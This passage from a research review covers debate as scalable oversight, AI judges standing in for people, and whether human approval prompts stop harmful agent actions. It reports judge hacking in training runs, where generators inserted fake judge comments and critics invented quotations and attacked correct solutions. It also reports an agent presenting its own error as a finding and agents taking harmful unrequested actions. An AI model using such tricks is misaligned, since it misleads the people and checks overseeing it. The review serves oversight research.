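| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 to 57 | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56 to 66 | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 63 to 71 | 1.0 |

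A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Carro and colleagues adjusted their p-values upwards because they ran many tests.

In the main debate condition, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. Random switching would also have produced some improvement, because more people started out wrong than right. But it would not explain why 35% of those who were wrong changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who were right. Consultancy changed more minds, but people who were right switched about as often as people who were wrong (44% and 41%). It also raised confidence the most.

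The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The two groups who went on to a discussion had first judged debates in the same way, and they gained 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, the 324 participants went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points. The comparison with consultancy is weaker evidence than the before-and-after result, because the consultancy group started 10 points ahead of the main debate group and chance alone would produce a final gap like theirs about a quarter of the time.

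Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit transfers to related questions, but their data do not establish this. After a debate on one question, 89 people answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% were right. The test of whether they did better than guessing gave a corrected p-value of 1.0. The researchers point out that people who answered the debated question did almost the same, with 57.6% right. However, the confidence interval for that difference runs from 15 points lower to 13 points higher, so the result is also consistent with the debate teaching people nothing about the related question.

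#### Votes and discussions

The best human result came from combining answers. After the experiment, the researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, the share of groups that were right rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains had a corrected p-value of 0.028.

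Much of this is simple arithmetic. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and judge independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time. Voting also lowers accuracy when most people are wrong, so the groups start from a lower score and their gain looks larger. Individual members of these groups improved by 13 points, and their majority answers by 19. After the debate, weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups by only two out of 72. The votes reuse answers from the other conditions, so they are not independent evidence that debate works.

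Discussion did not help. After groups of two to four people talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change. Confidence was still of some use for identifying correct answers. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

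### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to models that they considered weaker than Claude Opus 4.5:

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

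Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. The paper's title contrasts people, who corrected their judgements, with weaker AI models, which did not. This contrast is about how much debate improved each judge. The five larger models started with most answers right, and a judge that starts at 90% has little room to improve. All five finished well ahead of the human judges.

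To leave more room for improvement, the researchers put a true or false general belief into each model's instructions, which lowered starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but left Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 almost unchanged. Among GPT-5.2 judges given a false belief, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers had instructed the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

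Panels of AI judges did little better. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. In panels of copies that did not have to agree, a minority judge was more likely to give up the correct answer when it was right than to adopt it when it was wrong.

Discussion did raise the scores of panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had varied demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

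### Why the results differ

The human experiments gave judges different kinds of evidence and took their arguments from different sources:

| Experiment | Who argued | What the judge could consult | Without help | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | Hired writers | The story, for a limited time | 75% | 72% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Genuine quotations | Near 50% | 84% | 74% |
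| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Genuine quotations | Near 50% | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Genuine quotations | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Arguments with citations | 61–63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments only | 41–51% | 58% | 49% |

Debate helped most when judges could not read the source text but could trust quotations from it. Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge could not tell. The judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments already had the story and selected quotations, so the arguments could add less. Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, so anyone who had never heard of Concorde had to trust one debater without checking.

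Prior beliefs are another difference. In the main debate condition of the 2026 experiment, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below half, among people with a false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a true one. Neither change was significant on its own. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better when it gives judges information they lack than when it has to change a belief they already hold. That would fit the smaller gains on COVID-19 and unfamiliar science, although those experiments also lacked a hidden text with quotations that judges could trust.

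The results of both debate and consultancy depend on how skilled the debaters and consultants are. In 2023, GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also a poor liar as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. GPT-4's weak lying made consultancy look better than it would with a skilled liar.

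Khan and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This supports using debate as systems become more capable, as long as persuasion depends mainly on evidence, which it may not always do. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

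The size of debate's apparent advantage depends on the baseline. Part of its lead over consultancy may come from the judge hearing both sides, whether or not the debaters answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two effects, though with an AI judge. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time after one consultancy, 62.0% after two opposing consultancies and 65.7% after a debate. More than half of debate's advantage over a single consultancy therefore came from hearing a second case.

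*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in ordinary use, a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. That model will usually give the answer it considers most likely, which makes open consultancy the closest comparison. None of the human experiments in the table included open consultancy, so they cannot show whether a user would do better to set up a debate or just ask the model.

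### Debaters trained to win over people

Debate was designed for training, but none of these experiments trained debaters over a long period against human judges. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments from an existing model, and Rahman's and Carro's teams instructed existing models. A debater trained on many thousands of human verdicts could learn which mistakes people reliably make and build its arguments around them. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their student debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy. They expect that finding one would require AI debaters under much stronger pressure to win.

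Such an experiment would be expensive. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in their whole project, and training could require far more. Developers would therefore probably need a reward model to replace most of the human judges.

The existing experiments also used commercial models trained to be helpful and honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. A model told to argue for a falsehood may do so less skilfully than one that has learned to deceive. To test this, researchers could train one debater to win with false answers, leave its opponent unchanged, and measure how often human judges still choose the true answer.

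The questions were also much easier than the work that scalable oversight is meant for. Someone who read the story or looked up Concorde could have answered them without a debate. None of these experiments asked people to judge a long proof or a research result that even specialists would struggle to check. In such cases, the honest debater might not find the error either.

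## Can a weaker AI model stand in for the human judge?

Training models to debate takes far more verdicts than people can supply. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, ran 512 debates at each training step, so 100 steps required 51,200 verdicts. One person spending ten minutes on each verdict would need more than four years of full-time work. Khan and colleagues' 6,476 human judgements would have run out during the thirteenth step. Wells and colleagues estimated that a run with a small model as the judge cost about $250.

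People are also too slow for some of the work. An agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and a million tokens would take a person around 50 hours to read. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider fast human verdicts on such attempts hopelessly impractical. They expect developers to use current models to grade the training of the next ones, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.)

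If developers follow that plan, an experiment with a model as judge tests the arrangement they will use. If people will give the verdicts instead, the results carry over only under certain conditions. The model does not have to be as accurate as a person, because showing that debate beats another protocol only requires that debate would also win with human judges. But the model's disadvantage against the debaters has to resemble a person's, and good and bad arguments have to affect the model and people in similar ways. Because training reinforces whatever wins, people must also share any weaknesses in the model that training exploits. This is hard to check in advance because some weaknesses appear only after training has exploited them.

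### One model trained in two roles

According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. A 2024 Google DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested untrained debaters on mathematics, code and logic as well as on texts hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage was smaller and less consistent when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

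In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers reported a full training experiment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper that shares its title with Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. Each debate had four steps:

1. A generator writes a solution that ends in a final answer. Its private reasoning stays hidden from the critic and the judge.
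2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

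Training then adjusts the shared model in both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is not trained on the debates. After training, developers would keep only the first step, since the critic exists to improve the reward.

The researchers compared this with a single-player version, in which the judge reads the solution without a critique. They also trained a model on the true answers to estimate the best result a perfect judge could produce. In the other two conditions, they used the answers only to measure accuracy.

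| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

"Performance gap recovered" expresses debate's gain as a share of the gain that true answers would bring:

`(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%`

A score of 0% would mean that the critic added nothing, and 100% would mean that debate worked as well as an answer key. The percentage sounds larger than the two-point gain behind it, and small changes in the other figures can change it a lot. The 77.3% comes from one training run. If it were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap.

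The gain itself is better supported because it rests on three single-player runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The judge was also not much weaker than the model it supervised. When it solved the problems itself, it got 66.7% right, eight percentage points below the debate-trained generator's peak. People overseeing a system that surpasses every expert would face a much wider gap.

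### How long the judge stayed reliable

What happened after the peak matters more than the two points. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

`MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))`

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, while TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. An invented example shows why ordinary accuracy would be a poor warning. Suppose 75 of every 100 solutions are correct throughout training:

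| Stage | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Late | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 77% | 0.24 |

By the late stage, the judge accepts almost every solution. Its accuracy has fallen by only eight points, because most solutions are correct anyway, but its MCC has more than halved. The generator earns more reward without solving more problems.

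In the single-player runs, reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the generator's accuracy fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. This would be valuable for tasks with no answer key, where developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

The single-player generator had found crude ways to win, inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the generator's ability to win over the judge carried over to unseen problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a weakness in the judge may be much the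 same on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics.

Changing the judge's task did not prevent this. In one variant, the judge picked the better of two solutions, as human raters commonly do in RLHF, and the generator learned to exploit that judge even faster. A variant that required solutions in short numbered steps also did worse than the ordinary single-player version.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

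Debate alone did not stop the critic, which saw the solution first, from exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the generator's accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit.

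Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the 150-word limit has a drawback, because a critic may need more words to explain a subtle error. They also expect that players trained with debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the generator.

Even with the limit, the critic was not always honest. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did later, because the reward favoured objections. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also raised pedantic questions about the wording of the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this, comparing the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They are less comfortable with the critic's use of capital letters and its demands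 that the judge reject the solution.

The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the judge more reliable, and accuracy came close to the level in the main experiment. Replies had not helped the stronger judge.

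This weakened judge may be a better model of a person overseeing work they could not do, but it is also worrying. The extra round improved the verdicts, but the generator's replies also relied on bold text and accusations, so the round did not produce the careful exchange that the theory of debate describes.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a generator instructed to give wrong answers, which bears on whether debate can work with models that try to deceive. Training overrode the instruction, and the generator reached about the same peak accuracy as before. However, an instruction is easier to override than a tendency acquired in training, and the team left tests of such a tendency for later work.

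### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the opposite result for the judge. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult school competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The generator's accuracy rose under debate, ending between the single-player result and the result of training on true answers. But in the four-turn version, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

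The critic had found two strategies, both of which usually swayed the judge. In one, it always attacked the solution in harsh, emotive language. In the other, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

Accuracy can still rise under such a judge because training compares each attempt's reward with the average of eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but correct solutions still earn more than wrong ones on average, so training makes them more likely. The method stops working when the judge rejects correct and wrong solutions equally often.

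Wells and colleagues did not repeat their run with other random seeds to see how much the result varies by chance. They also worked harder on the debate instructions than on those for the single-player version. Kenton and colleagues add that Wells's starting model could already solve most of the problems, so it had less to learn. The two experiments agree more than their main results suggest, since Kenton's critic also overpowered the judge until the team limited how much it could write.

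It is unclear how much the critic's training contributes. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, found that a fixed critic helped about as much as one optimised along with the generator. In Kenton's preliminary runs, by contrast, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. The methods may explain the difference. Gould and colleagues selected the most successful of many sampled answers instead of training the model, and selection rarely finds a trick that the original model would almost never try. Like Kenton's team with the weakened judge, they found that extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit.

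### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A critic can help only if the judge gains something from reading the critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any models. A stronger model wrote a solution, a critic from the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition was open consultancy, in which the first model defended its own solution and there was no critic. The human experiments on debate lacked this condition.

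They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and wrong solutions. One judge that always agreed with the consultant was 60.8% accurate but had a macro-F1 of only 0.378. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solution alone | With the solver's defence | After debate |
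|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
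| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat the solver's defence in five of the eight rows. In one of those, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it read the solution without a defence as it did with debate. Debate came out ahead there only because the defence had misled the judge.

The first paper covered five of these pairings, and debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. It wasn't enough for the critic to find checking easier than solving, because that was true in all five pairings. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had no such advantage over the judge, and the judges largely stopped checking solutions themselves. The share of gpt-oss's correct verdicts that showed independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. These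 two problems always appeared together, and in the less capable models, so the data can't show which of them mattered. Elasky and colleagues call their rule a hypothesis, which is about as much as five pairings can support.

A judge may trust a strong critic too much. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead a strong critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of debate's benefit came from judges simply agreeing with a better-informed critic, despite instructions to check the solution themselves.

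A commenter on the post objected that this was a grading aid and hardly a debate, because the critic could agree and had no reason to deceive the judge. That may not matter for ordinary reward labelling, but it limits what the experiment can show about training, where the critics in Kenton's and Wells's runs learned to attack correct solutions.

### Where people and models err differently

Models and people share some weaknesses. Elasky's model judges followed a wrong critic, much as the people in Recchia's experiments grew more confident in wrong answers from GPT-4. Their average accuracy can also match, as it did for GPT-4o and the human judges in Rahman's study of COVID-19 claims. But two judges who are both 70% accurate can make mistakes on different questions, and a model trained with one as its judge would then learn to exploit different arguments than a model trained with the other.

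One clear difference between AI and human judges is knowledge. Most of the AI judges in Carro's experiment already knew most of the answers. Researchers can remove that advantage by choosing a smaller model, but the smallest judge in that experiment got worse after debate, while people improved.

Training also discovers different tricks against a weak model than against a human judge. Kenton's weakened judge accepted solutions containing lines such as "The judge is convinced", which would surely make a human reader suspicious. If people resist such tricks, the single-player version might work better with human judges, and debate's advantage would shrink. An invented quotation is more likely to fool both, at least when a person has no time to look up the original. People's response to very long critiques is harder to predict, since they might skip them instead of being persuaded.

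A model judge may also miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. According to Hong's 2026 report titled *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. Graders use the criteria they would apply to a member of staff, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In an earlier round of the tests, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge prone to the same mistake might reward it.

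A judge may also favour its own work. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes this preference in GPT-4 and two weaker models that scored summaries of news articles. Kenton's judge and generator were both Gemini models, and the judge and critic in each of Elasky's pairings came from the same family, so they may have shared errors that a person would catch. Shared origins don't explain all of a judge's errors, though, because Wells's Llama judge was just as vulnerable to harsh language from a Qwen critic.

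In mathematics, the answer key exposes such errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to extend debate to tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research, and suggest using a more powerful model in place of the key. If that model shares the judge's preferences, its grades could make training look successful when both models are wrong. Detecting this would still require some human grading.

Wells and colleagues assume that developers will tune the judge to agree with people on a small sample of debates. That would make it a better stand-in at the start of training, but training then changes the generator and critic to suit the judge. None of these training experiments included human judges. A stronger test would give people and the model judge the same debates from several points in a training run, including late ones. If the model judge became less reliable and people did not, the training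 would have exploited a weakness that only the model has.

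## Does a person who approves an agent's actions stop the harmful ones?

A judge in the training loop can get many verdicts wrong and still improve a model, as long as good answers win more often than bad ones. In the run-time loop, a single wrong verdict may be irreversible. If the developer in the earlier database example allows `DROP TABLE customers;`, the table is deleted even though she judged the previous 39 commands correctly.

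Companies that sell agents often present user approval as a safeguard. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", explaining that the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and that they could interrupt it at any point. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) reply that a pause button does not help people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

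### How agents involve people while they work

The most familiar form of run-time oversight is the approval prompt, which pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation, or hand control back so the person can change the action's details before it runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject each tool call.

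Some systems let users review an agent's plan before it starts work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present a plan for the user to accept or reject. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser, lets users edit the plan and take over the browser, and requires their approval for irreversible actions.

OpenAI's Operator, another browser agent, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences and worked on sensitive sites such as email only while the user was watching. It also declined some high-risk tasks, which protects users without requiring their attention.

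Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a newer arrangement, in which an automated check handles routine approvals. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, but a second model examines shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do damage. If this model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, which moved those users from in the loop to on the loop.

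*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner. They found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions that they could not see into or control well.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

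Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They refused 6, so these commands were also harder than average for people, which reduced the benefit of adding a second reviewer.

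Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed level. Approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading new ones closely, would produce this pattern. However, people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless testers unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point for each person. Anthropic did not report how it chose that point. Fatigue cannot be the main problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

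The study measured only one kind of mistake, and Anthropic gave no figures for how often the testers refused harmless commands. In a separate test that Anthropic reported in the engineering post, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 that Claude Code had taken for Anthropic's own employees.

However, the same post reports that the check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so attentive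 people do catch dangerous actions in real work.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product as it prepared to make it the default, and it did not publish the commands, so outsiders cannot tell how closely those commands resembled the cases the check was built to block. The testers may have been less careful than a developer protecting a live database, because they had no project of their own to lose, or more careful, because they knew they were being evaluated. Even fairly large corrections would leave some of the 75-point gap, but the catch rate itself could be quite different among people working on their own code.

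### What people do with real prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. That rate alone is weak evidence, because most prompts concern safe commands. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The comparison with plans has a similar problem, since people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because they think it is dangerous. The comparison does show that users readily refuse when they have an opinion about the question.

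Users' settings reveal more. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules let it run any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62% of users had either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. In those sessions, how well the user could judge an action made no difference, because the agent did not ask for approval.

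*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the collection includes only cases in which something went wrong, it cannot show how often a prompt prevented harm.

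Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. A gap remained at every level of severity.

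This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. They had to opt in to auto mode in those months, and those who did may have had different habits or worked on different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. The overall rates of serious harm would then be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for auto mode, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The result is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it can't establish that without the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

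### People who look and still miss the error

A person who clicks through a prompt has barely reviewed anything. More time and a better display might fix this, and several studies have given reviewers both.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of traces, the records of plans, actions and screenshots that an agent shows its user. Each study used Magentic-UI and involved 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, people used the agent for everyday tasks. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed.

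The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, the least effective summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, the most effective. Each design was tested on different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect task difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

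For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements into a new display and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people judged eight answers each, four with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages reveal the counts behind them:

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
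| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display. Their accuracy rose slightly, but only because they wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. They caught errors faster, but felt more confident about the errors they accepted. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Everyone could also use the web freely, and some redid the task themselves, which may have evened out the scores. The display also had a flaw that real products could share. The researchers wrote its annotations from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick.

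In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where a review fails. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. In one of these two tasks, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

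Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check:

| Stage of the review | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
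| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages.) The largest loss came between the first two rows. People reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to reveal the missing refunds. Testing a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, would have exposed the defect in seconds, but someone had to think of that test.

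The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Obvious failures also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when a successful task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the contrast as suggestive.

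After three tasks, participants received feedback on which of their solutions had actually worked. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the right risk, and they understood the results better. Practice could explain some of the improvement. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with one defect fixed 8% of the time and another 75%, and all were much smaller than ordinary software projects.

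### How experienced developers decide what to check

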